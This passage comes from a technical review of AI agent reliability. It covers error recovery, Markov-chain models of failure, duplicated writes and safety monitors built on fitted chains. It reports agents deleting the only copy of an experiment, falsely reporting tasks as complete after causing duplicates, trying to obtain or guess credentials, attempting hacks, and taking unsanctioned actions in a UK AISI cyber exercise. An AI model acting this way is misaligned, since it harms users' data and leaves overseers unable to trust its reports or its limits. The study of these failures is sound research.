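Hu, Li and colleagues tested recovery directly in *CUA-Recovery* (2026), using the benchmark for ordinary computer applications from the previous section. They took failed trajectories from six agents, located the step that caused each failure, and had experts repair any unrelated earlier mistakes. Each agent then resumed its own work 0 to 25 steps after the bad step, with no warning about the mistake, and had up to 100 more steps to finish. GPT 5.5 did best, but even from its best starting point it completed only 25.5% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 never exceeded 7.7%.

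These rates are lower than an agent's recovery rate across all its errors. Every starting point comes from a task the same agent had already failed, so the test leaves out the errors that agents repaired the first time.

### Noticing an error and going back

Noticing an error helped little in Hu and colleagues' test. Averaged over the six agents, the success rate was 15.6% when the agent recognised that something was wrong and 12.2% when it didn't. Agents often named the problem but left the wrong data in place, or corrected one copy and missed the others. Similarly, an agent or a tool flagged a deviation in 31% of Wang and colleagues' 95 failed trajectories, but no response removed it. A study of failures would, however, miss most responses that worked.

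One remedy is to return the agent to a point before the error. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failures. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents can return to an earlier state on their own, using ordinary mouse and keyboard actions. They started from a successful trajectory, let the agent deviate from it for one or five steps, and then checked whether it returned to that state. Since a screenshot may not show a changed setting, they tested this by replaying the remaining actions of the original trajectory to see whether these still completed the task.

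Agents rarely returned to the earlier state unless instructed to. EvoCUA-32B, the strongest of the open models, did so less than 1% of the time. Explicit instructions that included a picture of the state to restore raised the rate by about 18 percentage points on average across the agents. The low rates don't mean that agents can't repair errors, because an agent that fixes an error and carries on without returning to the earlier state doesn't count as recovering here.

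Adding recovery attempts had a small effect on whole-task success rates. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 39.4% to between 40.2% and 44.3%, depending on what information the agent received. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, while EvoCUA-32B fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. Results varied by up to four points between repetitions, so most of these changes could be noise. When an agent returned to a slightly wrong state, it sometimes continued as if the state were correct. In one case it clicked an alignment button without first selecting the text, because the cursor was already over the button.

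There is better evidence that agents can learn to recover and that this helps them complete tasks. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B on 8,577 trajectories in which an agent had made a real error and then repaired it. On a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the share it solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 9.2% to 24.5%. The same amount of training on ordinary successful trajectories from the same workflows raised it only to 13.8%. This suggests that practice at repair helps more than extra practice at the tasks themselves, at least for a fairly weak model. These results are for tasks the model started from scratch. When the trained model resumed its own earlier failed attempts, it finished only 4.7% of them even when it took over right after the bad step, compared with 1.2% before training.

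### A model with three states

A simple model shows how much a given rate of repair is worth. At any moment, a trajectory is in one of three states:

- **Clean:** it contains no uncorrected error.
- **Contaminated:** it contains an uncorrected error, but the agent can still save the task.
- **Failed:** the task is lost.

At each step, a clean trajectory becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated one becomes clean again with probability r, fails with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated. A failed trajectory stays failed.

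If q is 3% and b is 5%, a trajectory without repair (r = 0) has an 11% chance of completing 100 steps without failing. That is the sum of a 4.8% chance that it never picks up an error and a 6.2% chance that it picks one up that hasn't yet caused a failure.

Now suppose the agent repairs an error with probability 25% at each contaminated step. Of 1,000 trajectories, 970 are clean after one step and 30 are contaminated. At the second step, 29 of the clean ones pick up an error. Of the 30 contaminated ones, on average 7.5 become clean, 1.5 fail and 21 stay as they are. Continuing in this way gives:

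| After step | Clean | Contaminated | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 970 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 948 | 50 | 2 |
| 3 | 932 | 64 | 4 |
| 10 | 881 | 87 | 32 |
| 100 | 580 | 59 | 361 |

So 64% survive 100 steps, almost six times as many as without repair.

After about ten steps, the contaminated share of the surviving trajectories settles at around 9%. Since 5% of contaminated trajectories fail at each step, the hazard settles at about 0.46% per step. The hazard starts at zero, because a clean trajectory can't fail at its first step, and rises over the first few steps even though q, r and b stay constant. A rising hazard at the start of a trajectory therefore doesn't show that the agent is getting worse.

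### The long-run hazard

A short argument gives the long-run hazard approximately. When a contaminated trajectory leaves that state, it does so by repair or by failure, in the ratio r to b. The chance that a given error ends in failure is therefore b/(r+b), which is one in six with r = 25% and b = 5%. If nearly all surviving trajectories are clean, errors begin at a rate of about q per step, so

long-run hazard ≈ q × b/(r+b)

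In the example, this is 3% divided by six, or 0.5% per step, close to the exact 0.46%.

| Repair rate r | Errors that end in failure | Approximate hazard | Exact long-run hazard | Exact survival, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 11% |
| 5% | 50% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 31% |
| 10% | 33% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 44% |
| 25% | 17% | 0.5% | 0.46% | 64% |
| 50% | 9% | 0.27% | 0.26% | 77% |

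The approximation needs q to be much smaller than r+b, so that errors disappear much faster than they arise. If an agent errs at 30% of clean steps, repairs 2% of contaminated steps and fails at 1% of them, the approximation gives a hazard of 10%, but the true hazard can't exceed 1% because only contaminated trajectories fail. The trajectory must also be much longer than the typical life of an error, which is 1/(r+b) steps. In the earlier example, errors last 20 steps on average without repair, so the hazard takes a long time to reach 3%. Assuming a 3% hazard from the first step would give a survival rate of 5% instead of 11%.

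The first improvements in repair raise survival the most. Going from no repair to a 5% chance per step adds 20 percentage points, while going from 25% to 50% adds 13. Even if the agent repaired 95% of errors at the next step and the other 5% caused failure there, about 13% of trajectories would fail within 100 steps. Reducing failures further would require fewer errors or less damaging ones. In the example with r = 25%, halving either q or b lowers the long-run hazard about as much as doubling r.

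### From survival to success

Real tasks end, so we add a success state to the model. Suppose that at each step a clean trajectory stays clean with probability 95%, becomes contaminated with probability 3%, or succeeds with probability 2%. A contaminated trajectory behaves as before and can't succeed until the agent repairs the error.

This is an absorbing Markov chain: a model in which the next state depends only on the present one, and some states, here success and failure, are never left. The chance of success depends on how many steps a trajectory can expect to spend in the clean state before it ends. Call this number c, and let x be the expected number of steps in the contaminated state. A trajectory starts clean, which counts as one step, and every later clean step follows either a clean or a contaminated one. With r = 25%, this gives two equations:

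c = 1 + 0.95c + 0.25x

x = 0.03c + 0.70x

The second equation gives x = 0.1c. Substituting this into the first gives c = 40, so x = 4. A trajectory averages 40 clean steps, each with a 2% chance of completing the task, so its chance of success is 40 × 0.02 = 80%. Its chance of failure is 4 × 0.05 = 20%.

For larger models, the same calculation uses a matrix. *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, which applies such chains to agents, credits the method to Kemeny and Snell and notes that Cheung used it for software reliability. Let Q hold the probabilities of moving between the unfinished states, with one row for each starting state. Here, its rows are (0.95, 0.03) for clean and (0.25, 0.70) for contaminated. The entries of Q × Q are the probabilities of being in each unfinished state two steps later, those of Q × Q × Q three steps later, and so on. Adding them all up, including the starting step, gives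 the expected number of visits to each state:

N = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + … = (I − Q)⁻¹

I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The sum is the matrix version of 1 + x + x² + … = 1/(1−x), and it is finite if every trajectory eventually ends. N is called the fundamental matrix. In the example, I − Q has the rows (0.05, −0.03) and (−0.25, 0.30), and its determinant is 0.05 × 0.30 − 0.03 × 0.25 = 0.0075. Inverting I − Q gives the expected visits in the table below.

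| Repair rate | Starting state | Clean steps | Contaminated steps | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Clean | 40 | 4 | 80% | 20% |
| 25% | Contaminated | 33.3 | 6.7 | 67% | 33% |
| 0 | Clean | 20 | 12 | 40% | 60% |
| 0 | Contaminated | 0 | 20 | 0% | 100% |

Repair doubles the chance of success, from 40% to 80%. It also doubles the average number of errors per trajectory, from 20 × 0.03 = 0.6 to 1.2, because repaired trajectories go on long enough to make new errors. A tester who ranked agents by errors per trajectory would therefore rank the agent with repair lower, even though it succeeds more often.

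With or without repair, a trajectory has a 2/(2+3), or 40%, chance of completing the task before its first error. The other 60% make an error, and with repair two-thirds of them still succeed. The corresponding recovery rate that Rahman and colleagues measured was 30.5%. If the example's agent recovered only that often, its success rate would be 40% + 60% × 0.305, or about 58%.

The long-run hazard gives the same results more quickly. At each clean step, the agent has a 2% chance of completing the task and a 0.5% chance of making an error that will end in failure, so its chance of success is 2/(2 + 0.5), or 80%. Without repair, the chance of making such an error rises to 3%, and the chance of success falls to 2/(2 + 3), or 40%. The formula qb/(r+b) is exact here because the calculation counts only clean steps.

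The model assumes that a repaired trajectory is as good as new and that an old error is as easy to repair as a fresh one. Hu and colleagues' data allow a rough check of the second assumption, because their agents took over at six different distances from the error. GPT 5.5's success rate stayed between 18.9% and 25.5% with no clear trend, which fits the assumption. EvoCUA-32B's success rate does not fit it, falling from 6.4% right after the error to 2.3% after 25 steps. The comparison is weak because the set of tasks also changes with distance, from 602 test cases at the shortest to 231 at the longest. The first assumption clearly fails for the agents in Bang and colleagues' study that went back to a slightly wrong state and carried on.

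### Acts that repair can't undo

From here on, a failure is an irreversible act that a claim rules out, such as deleting the only copy of a file. The claim fails even if the agent goes on to complete its task. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to compute. The benchmark scored the trajectory as solved.

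Repair can still lower the chance of a forbidden action if it happens before the action. An earlier section described an agent that takes a forbidden action at 0.01% of steps when its work is correct and at 1% of steps when it is working from an uncorrected error. Suppose it picks up such an error at 3% of clean steps. Without repair, the chance of a forbidden action within 100 steps is about 48%. If the agent has a 25% chance of repairing an error at each step, the chance falls to about 10%, because the agent spends much less time working from an error. Repair after the action doesn't help, so the repair rate doesn't matter when the error is itself the forbidden action, as when an agent deletes the wrong file.

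A common example is a duplicated write, where a write is a request that changes something in an outside service, such as a payment, an email or a new support ticket. If the connection drops before the reply arrives, the agent can't tell whether the service carried out the request. Resending a payment may charge the customer twice, but not resending it may leave the bill unpaid.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested this in LIMBO, a set of six simulated services that keep a record of every change. (This is not the Li who measured correlated errors in security agents.) LIMBO counts a duplicate even if the agent later reverses it, since a refunded double charge was still charged. Li injected faults into 25,930 trajectories, and the results for the six strongest models depended mainly on the type of fault:

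| What went wrong | Trajectories with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The service carried out the request, but its reply was lost | 0.5% |
| The service carried out the request 90 seconds later | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

When only the reply was lost, the agents checked whether the payment or message had gone through before trying again. This check fails if the original request is still on its way, because the agent finds nothing, sends the request again, and both go through. When the network delivers a request twice, the agent sees no error that would prompt it to check.

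Li proves that checking can't fully solve the problem of late requests, because an agent can't tell a lost request from one that will arrive after a very long delay. An agent that always completes the task when a request is lost must eventually resend it, so it will also resend a delayed request and cause a duplicate if the delay is long enough. Waiting helps only if the maximum delay is known and short. When every late request arrived after 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking completed the task without duplicates in 99% of trajectories. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour achieved this in only 84%, and the average trajectory took 50 simulated minutes.

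Services can prevent most duplicates with idempotency keys, which are labels that agents attach to requests. The service carries out at most one request per label. When every service accepted keys, agents used them in 98% of trajectories, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key. In the model, keys lower the hazard of the harmful act without reducing the agent's errors.

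*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) measured the same problem by running each task twice with identical settings, once normally and once with a fault. Two small Llama models completed 84% of the tasks in the normal runs. When the fault was a reply lost after the write had gone through, they completed 47% of the tasks they had completed in the normal runs, with a duplicate write counted as a failure. When the agent's software automatically repeated any failed request up to three times, 53% of all trajectories contained a duplicate write.

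This rate is far above the 0.5% in LIMBO, partly because the models were weaker, but also because automatic retries happen before the model can check anything. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was tested on both, caused duplicates in 66% of trajectories with automatic retries in *UndoBench*. In LIMBO, where it chose whether to repeat a request, the rate was 14% for lost replies, misleading error messages and partly completed batches combined. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but Li also found that automatic retries raised the duplicate rate to 50% within LIMBO.

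The timing of the fault mattered just as much. Sah and colleagues tested Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 with automatic retries on tasks that they could complete normally. When the fault came before the write, the agents recovered in 78% of cases and never caused a duplicate. When it came after the write, they recovered in 21%. Resending the request is a good repair if the write hasn't happened yet, but otherwise it repeats the write, so a harness that retries more often can raise both the success rate and the risk of duplicates. Wang and colleagues note that agents restored from a checkpoint can also repeat actions they had already carried out, including payments.

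These rates apply only to trajectories with a fault, so estimating the failure rate of a deployment also requires knowing how often faults occur. Suppose one write in 1,000 arrives late and the agent duplicates 56% of those. The hazard of a duplicate is then 0.056% per write, and a trajectory with 100 writes has about a 5% chance of at least one duplicate. Outages tend to affect many writes at once, which would concentrate the duplicates in fewer trajectories, but the chance can't exceed 5.6%, the sum of the 100 per-write hazards. Developers can't rely on the agent's final report to count duplicates, because agents in LIMBO reported the task as completed in 90% of the trajectories in which they had caused one.

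## Can a Markov chain be fitted to real agent traces?

A Markov chain is easy to fit to any set of agent traces (recorded logs of trajectories), but its predictions are trustworthy only if the next state depends on the present state alone. TraceToChain, a fitting procedure that checks this assumption, works well on simulated traces. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) ran a similar check on traces from a language-model agent and rejected the assumption. In this section, a failure is a task the agent does not complete, and a violation is a forbidden event.

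### From logs to a chain

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* introduces TraceToChain, which works in seven stages:

1. Describe each step by a few features, such as the tool the agent called, whether the call was a retry, and any error code.
2. Group similar steps into clusters, which become the chain's states. The software tries several numbers of clusters and keeps the one that separates the steps most cleanly.
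3. Count how often each state follows each other state, and how often a trajectory ends in success or failure from each state.
4. Smooth the counts by adding 1 to every one of them, including the zeros, then turn them into probabilities.
5. Check whether the present state is enough to predict the next one, or whether the state before it also matters.
6. Compare the times to success that the chain predicts with the observed ones.
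7. Attach intervals that show how uncertain the probabilities are.

For example, suppose a chain has five states, one of which is "retrying". If the agent visits that state 100 times and the task fails immediately after four of those visits, the raw failure rate is 4%. Smoothing adds one imaginary visit for each of the seven possible next outcomes (five states, success and failure), so the estimate becomes 5/107, or 4.7%.

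The fifth stage compares a first-order chain, which predicts the next state from the present one alone, with a second-order chain, which uses the last two. The second-order chain always fits at least as well because it has more adjustable probabilities, 150 instead of 30 in a five-state model. TraceToChain therefore uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which balances fit against complexity. The second-order chain has the better AIC only if it raises the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data) by more than one unit for each extra probability, or 120 units here.

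The sixth stage uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves. TraceToChain accepts a chain only if it passes both tests. If the chain fails either, the user should split the data, choose other features or use a richer model.

### What the simulations show

In 30 sets of traces simulated from a first-order chain, TraceToChain accepted the chain every time. In 15 sets simulated with second-order memory, the AIC test rejected the first-order chain every time, but the time-to-success test never did. The simulated memory was strong, with AIC favouring the second-order chain by more than 1,300 points in every set, so these results give little indication of how well the AIC test detects weaker memory.

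Another weakness of the time-to-success test is that it uses only successful trajectories. An agent with a 2% chance of succeeding and a 0.5% chance of failing at each step eventually succeeds 80% of the time, while one with these probabilities reversed succeeds 20% of the time. For both agents, a trajectory has a 2.5% chance of ending at each step, so their successful trajectories have the same distribution of lengths, with an average of 40 steps. The test can't tell the agents apart, which makes it a poor check on claims about failure.

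The main validation used simulated traces for seven agent designs, with 400 trajectories each. For each design, TraceToChain fitted a chain to half the trajectories and predicted the other half's reliability curve, which gives the chance of success within any number of steps up to 50. The largest error on any curve was 5.3 percentage points, and the median of the seven curves' largest errors was 4.8 points. Errors of this size are small enough for comparing agents with quite different success rates, but far too large to support a claim that failures are rare.

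These traces came from an absorbing Markov chain with some noise added to the features, so the validation shows that the procedure can recover a chain when there is one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* states that this does not prove that real agent traces follow such a chain. The paper leaves the same held-out test on real coding or customer-service trajectories for future work, because the test needs stable definitions of each step's features.

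Comparing a fitted chain's success rate with the observed rate in the same logs does not test whether the steps are Markov. If every logged trajectory ends in success or failure, an unsmoothed chain always reproduces the observed success rate, however much the steps depend on history. Every arrival in a nonterminal state has a matching departure in the counts, so the chain's expected visits to each state equal the average in the logs, and its share of trajectories that end in success also matches.

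The model from the previous section shows that a chain can match the overall success rate and still be wrong about when failures happen. In that model, the agent averaged 40 clean steps and 4 contaminated ones per trajectory and succeeded 80% of the time. A tester who can't tell clean steps from contaminated ones might merge them into one state, "working", with a success rate of 1.82% per step and a failure rate of 0.45%. The merged chain also gives 80% success. But it gives a 2.2% chance of failure in the first five steps, twice the true 1.1%, because it lets a trajectory fail without first picking up an error.

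### Choosing the states

Merging is hard to avoid, because an agent working from the wrong file makes the same kinds of tool calls as one working from the right file. Based on the features it uses, TraceToChain's first stage would usually put both in the same cluster.

The choice of states can change the result a great deal. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* derives two chains for ReAct, a common agent design that alternates reasoning with tool calls. Both come from MAST, a public study of agent failures. In the six-state chain, between 29% and 51% of the runs that end from any given state are successes, so the overall success rate must lie in that range. The nine-state chain gives an overall success rate of 5.8%. The chains may also differ in their inputs, but a reader who saw only one would have no reason to suspect the other's result.

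*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) instead builds the states from true-or-false safety conditions that experts write. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each possible combination of answers is a state. This keeps the chain focused on the relevant danger, provided the experts have listed every condition that matters.

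*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the experts with a decision tree. The tree splits the agent's recorded variables, such as the number of files written, wherever a split best predicts the next tool call. Every log includes the next call, so nobody has to label anything, but two situations with the same likely next call and very different risks can end up in the same state. Koohestani and colleagues plan to split such states when they produce misleading predictions, but have not yet built that part.

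*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to solving the problem of steps that look alike. A language model first sorts actions and results into categories. An algorithm then merges two points in the logs only if what follows them is similar, so two steps in the same category can belong to different states. *ATLAS* learns chains from 20 trajectories per machine for an agent that tries to break into deliberately vulnerable computers. With so few trajectories, the algorithm can detect only large differences in what follows, and a rare failure would usually not appear at all.

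### Why agents break the assumption

A better choice of states helps only partly, because the model reads the history at each step and no short list of states can capture everything in it. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) examined how earlier turns of a conversation affect whether a model repeats a behaviour. The latest turn mattered most, but turns two and three back still had a noticeable effect.

Dhodapkar and Pishori found similar memory in 357 trajectories of Claude Sonnet working on 40 office and technical tasks in a simulated environment. They assigned every step one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated", based on the most sensitive data the agent had read, the most powerful kind of tool it had used, and whether its actions were reversible. A statistical test rejected a first-order chain over these levels (p < 0.001), even though the levels summarise the agent's past, which should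 make such a chain more plausible.

They judged that using a first-order chain loses little accuracy in practice. It predicted the next level correctly 75.3% of the time, compared with 81.6% for a second-order chain and 83.6% for a third-order one. But the most likely next level in their first-order chain is always the current one, so 75.3% is probably just the share of steps at which the level didn't change.

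If their log-likelihoods are averages per step over the 2,375 steps used for fitting, as seems likely, the second-order chain's total log-likelihood is about 200 higher than the first-order chain's, with at most 80 extra probabilities to estimate. TraceToChain's AIC test would then reject the first-order chain too.

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026), however, found that first-order chains were adequate for most of the reasoning-model runs it tested. One of its tests squares the matrix of one-step transition probabilities and compares the result with the observed two-step frequencies, which should agree if the chain is first-order. The match was better than for randomly shuffled sequences, but that is a weak baseline. The states were also inferred from a model's reasoning, with no tools or outside systems that could add memory.

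The transition counts also pool a transition at step 5 with the same transition at step 200, so if accuracy falls as the context grows, the chain will overestimate the failure rate at early steps and underestimate it at late ones. Adding the step number to the state would fix this, but it multiplies the number of probabilities to estimate, and those for late steps would be estimated from the few trajectories that get that far.

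A fitted chain underestimates success if the tester counts trajectories that ran out of steps as ordinary failures. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of completing its task at each step, never fails, and is limited to 50 steps. Of 1,000 trajectories, about 395 succeed and 605 reach the limit. Counting those 605 as failures gives a failure rate of about 1.5% per step, although the true rate is zero. The fitted chain then predicts 29% success within 50 steps, compared with 39.5% in the data. Within 100 steps it predicts 36%, but the true figure is 63%.

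TraceToChain counts the steps of a trajectory cut off at the limit but doesn't assign it an outcome. This works if these trajectories would have continued like others in the same state. If many of them were stuck in loops that the features don't capture, the estimated success rate would be too high.

### When smoothing invents the failure rate

Smoothing adds a number to the counts so that a state seen 20 times without a failure isn't assigned a failure rate of exactly zero. Twenty visits are too few to justify that estimate. But when failures are rare, the added number can determine the whole result.

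Suppose an agent visits one state of a five-state chain 500 times without failing. TraceToChain adds one imaginary failure and six other imaginary outcomes, so the estimated failure rate is 1/507, or about 0.2% per visit. A trajectory that visits the state 40 times then has an estimated 1 − (506/507)⁴⁰, or 7.6%, chance of failing there, all of it due to the imaginary failure. The table shows how the estimate changes with choices unrelated to the agent.

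| Visits, all without a failure | Added to each count | Failure rate per visit | Chance of failure in 40 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 in one state | 1 | 0.20% | 7.6% |
| 500 in one state | 0.1 | 0.02% | 0.8% |
| 500 in one state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same 500, split evenly into five states | 1 | 0.90% | 30% |
| 5,000 in one state | 1 | 0.02% | 0.8% |

Each new state created by the split receives its own imaginary failure, so a tester who uses more detailed states, perhaps to make the Markov assumption more realistic, will get a higher estimated failure rate from the same failure-free record.

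TraceToChain reports two kinds of interval, which would differ greatly here. One uses the smoothed counts and treats each visit as an independent observation. It gives a failure rate of 0.005% to 0.73% per visit, or a 0.2% to 25% chance of failure over 40 visits. The wide range is a fair warning of the uncertainty, but its lower end is above zero only because smoothing added an imaginary failure.

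The other is a bootstrap, which draws many new sets of trajectories from the logged ones, with repeats allowed, and refits the chain to each set. No logged trajectory contains a failure, so none of the new sets does either, and every refit gives about 0.2%. The resulting interval is very narrow and looks like a precise measurement. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, the two kinds of interval mostly agree, but that comparison covers movements between states, which are common.

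Leaving out smoothing has the opposite problem. Koohestani and colleagues treat any transition that never occurred in the logs as impossible. This suits their aim of flagging unusual behaviour, but it would give a predicted failure rate of zero after 500 visits without a failure. For a safety claim, the tester should report that there were no failures in 500 visits and derive a bound on the failure rate from that result.

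Wang, Poskitt and colleagues add 1 only to the counts of transitions that the experts consider possible. For example, a car that has crashed can't reach its destination, so that transition stays at zero. This removes some absurd predictions, but a forbidden but possible event still has 1 added to its count even if it never occurred. They also applied their method to a simulated self-driving car, which doesn't use a language model, and where some changes of state occurred less than once in 100,000 steps. With smoothing, their strongest guarantee would have needed an impractical amount of data, so they dropped the smoothing and used a weaker guarantee.

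### Chains that predict violations

Researchers mostly fit chains to violations to warn of them while the agent is still working. The ProbGuard software looks up the agent's current state, calculates the chance that the agent will stay safe, and intervenes if that chance falls below a threshold. On household tasks, an agent using GPT-4o-mini behaved unsafely in 40.6% of trajectories and completed the task in 59.4%. Stopping it whenever the predicted chance of staying safe fell below 90% cut the unsafe share to 2.6%, but completion fell to 10.4%. When the agent was instead warned and allowed to choose another action, it behaved unsafely in 14.1% of trajectories and completed the task in 47.7%.

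These results show that the warnings can be useful, but not that the predicted probabilities are accurate. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues fitted each chain to only 30 trajectories. For household tasks, they need between 530 and 100,000 trajectories to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that a prediction is within 10 percentage points of the truth. Even that margin would make the guarantee of little use for a violation that happens once in 1,000 trajectories. The guarantee also assumes that the chain's states are adequate, and they name the Markov assumption as a main threat to their results.

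Koohestani and colleagues have weaker evidence. They tested their software on 1,000 ordinary traces of randomised file operations and 1,000 with planted anomalies. It caught unusual lengths and unusual mixes of reading and writing, but raised many false alarms about the mixes. They attribute the false alarms to states that are too broad.

Dhodapkar and Pishori use a chain whose only end state is "violated". Because it has no end state for finishing the task, the chain predicts that every agent will eventually commit a violation. They note that real agents finish and stop, and recommend using only the risk over a limited number of steps.

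Pooling the tasks hides large differences between them, even over a few steps. Under the pooled probabilities that Dhodapkar and Pishori published, a trajectory that starts out safe has about a 44% chance of a violation within eight steps, roughly the average length. But violations occurred in 3% of code-debugging trajectories, 4% in system administration, 80% in data handling and 100% in research and communication. In the pooled chain, a trajectory at the "mild" risk level was also more likely to reach a violation within five steps than one at the "critical" level (46% compared with 30%), because communication tasks often went straight from "mild" to a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore fitted a separate chain to each kind of task.

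The monitor built on these separate chains caught 94.7% of violations in 72 test trajectories, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms in 11.8% of the safe ones. Raising an alarm on every data-handling or communication task, without looking at any steps, would do about as well. On the full data, this rule would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and raised false alarms on 20 of the 171 safe trajectories (12%). The monitor's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the chain describes how an agent moves towards a violation. The labels are also crude, because the system counts sending an email after reading sensitive data as a violation even if the email leaves the data out. This may partly explain the 100% violation rate in communication tasks.

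## What if some trajectories are at risk from the start?

If a small share of trajectories carries most of the risk from the start, far fewer trajectories fail than the independence formula predicts from the average error rate. The failure rate also rises ever more slowly with length, because the riskiest trajectories fail early. A mixture model describes this by giving each trajectory its own error rate, drawn from a distribution, and treating its steps as independent given that rate. In this section, an error is a step that goes wrong, the agent continues after an error, and a trajectory fails if it contains at least one error.

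### Two types of trajectory

Suppose an agent understands its task in 90% of trajectories and makes no errors in them. In the other 10%, it misreads the task, and each step has a 10% chance of being wrong. In 1,000 trajectories of 50 steps, the 100 misread ones contain about 500 errors, which is 1% of all 50,000 steps.

With p = 1%, the independence formula predicts that 39.5% of trajectories fail. The actual rate is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9⁵⁰), or 9.9%. The 500 errors occur in about 99 trajectories, roughly five in each, whereas independent errors would have occurred in about 395. Making trajectories longer can't raise the failure rate above 10%, because the other 90% of trajectories never fail.

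The average hazard starts at 1%, drops to 0.37% after ten clean steps and is below 0.01% after 50. The same selection effect may also explain the falling hazards in METR's data.

Sometimes the task itself determines whether a trajectory is at risk. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes computer tasks that open on a login screen but provide no username or password. Every production Claude model tried to obtain or guess credentials in 100% of these trajectories. If one task in 100 opened this way in a deployment, about 1% of trajectories would contain such an attempt, whether the tasks took 20 steps or 2,000. Mythos 5.1 also tried more serious hacks in about 20% of the login trajectories. The missing password can't fully explain those hacks, because it was missing in the other 80% too.

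An average can hide such differences between tasks. Anthropic also counted how often models misused credentials during training. On a fixed set of older training tasks, its classifier flagged fewer than 0.01% of each model's trajectories, and none of Mythos 5.1's. It flagged 0.43% of trajectories across Mythos 5.1's full training mix, which included newer tasks. Most of those flagged trajectories must therefore come from tasks outside the older set.

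### A continuous spread of rates

Real trajectories are unlikely to fall into exactly two types. The usual model for a continuous spread is the beta distribution, which gives an error rate q the density

q^(a−1) × (1−q)^(b−1) / B(a, b)

The numbers a and b set the shape, and B(a, b) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The average rate is a/(a+b). A trajectory with rate q has no errors in n steps with probability (1−q)^n. Multiplying the density by this factor only raises the exponent of (1−q) by n, so averaging over all trajectories gives

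P(no failure in n steps) = B(a, b+n) / B(a, b)

The right-hand side equals the product of n fractions, b/(a+b), (b+1)/(a+b+1), and so on. With a = 0.1 and b = 9.9, the average rate is again 1%. The first fractions are 9.9/10, 10.9/11 and 11.9/12, and the product of the first 50 is 0.832, so about 17% of 50-step trajectories fail. About half of all trajectories have a per-step error rate below 0.01%, and about 6% have a rate above 5%.

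| Steps | Independence formula | Beta, a = 0.1, b = 9.9 | Two types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% | 6.5% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 16.8% | 9.9% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 26.6% | 10.0% |

The fractions also give the hazard after k clean steps, a/(a+b+k), which here is 1% at the start, 0.5% after ten clean steps and 0.17% after 50. The hazard never reaches zero, and it falls slowly enough that the per-trajectory failure rate keeps rising, with no ceiling like the 10% in the two-type case.

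The correlation within a trajectory measures how strongly errors at two of its steps are associated. For the beta distribution it is 1/(a+b+1), which here is 1/11, or about 0.09. Even with a correlation this small, knowing that one step has an error raises the chance of an error at any other step of that trajectory from 1% to 10%.

For any mixture, this correlation is the variance of the rates divided by p(1−p), where p is the average rate. In the two-type case it is 0.0009/0.0099, which is also 1/11. The two mixtures therefore have the same average error rate and the same correlation, yet 17% of trajectories fail in one and 10% in the other. The average rate and the correlation alone don't determine the trajectory failure rate.

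The beta formula also works for repeated attempts at one task, with each attempt taking the place of a step. In *APIFlow-Bench*, gpt-5.4-mini passed all five attempts at a task far more often than it would have if the attempts were independent. A beta distribution with a = 0.38 and b = 0.84 matches both its 68.5% pass rate and the 42% of tasks it passed every time, and implies a correlation of 0.45 between two attempts at the same task. Postman accounted for such correlation when it calculated its uncertainty intervals. Each model made 55 attempts at the full 20-subtask chains, five in each of eleven worlds, and treating these as 55 independent observations would have made the intervals about half as wide as they should be.

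### Nineteen actions in ten trajectories

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published its *Incident Report* on 122 attempts by seven models at a cybersecurity exercise with open internet access. The Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions, meaning actions outside the limits of the test, in ten of the 122 trajectories. If the 19 actions had occurred in trajectories at random, they would have appeared in about 18 of them (122 × (1 − (121/122)¹⁹)).

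Differences between models explain only a little of the clustering. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions in its 43 trajectories, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 trajectories. The other five models took none in 44 trajectories. If each model's actions were scattered at random over its own trajectories, they would still be spread over about 16 trajectories.

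Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the 17 actions by Mythos 5 fell in nine of its 43 trajectories. If the actions had been scattered at random, they would have fallen in about 14 trajectories on average, and the chance of their falling in nine or fewer would have been about one in 2,800. This assumes that each action was equally likely to fall in any trajectory. If some trajectories were much longer than others, actions scattered at random over steps would be somewhat concentrated in the longer ones.

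The count doesn't show how the clustering arose. The nine trajectories could have had about two of the 17 actions each, or one could have had nine and the other eight one each. In the second case, only that one trajectory would look clustered. UK AISI writes that the cases came mainly from "a single sustained line of activity by one agent", which fits the second pattern better.

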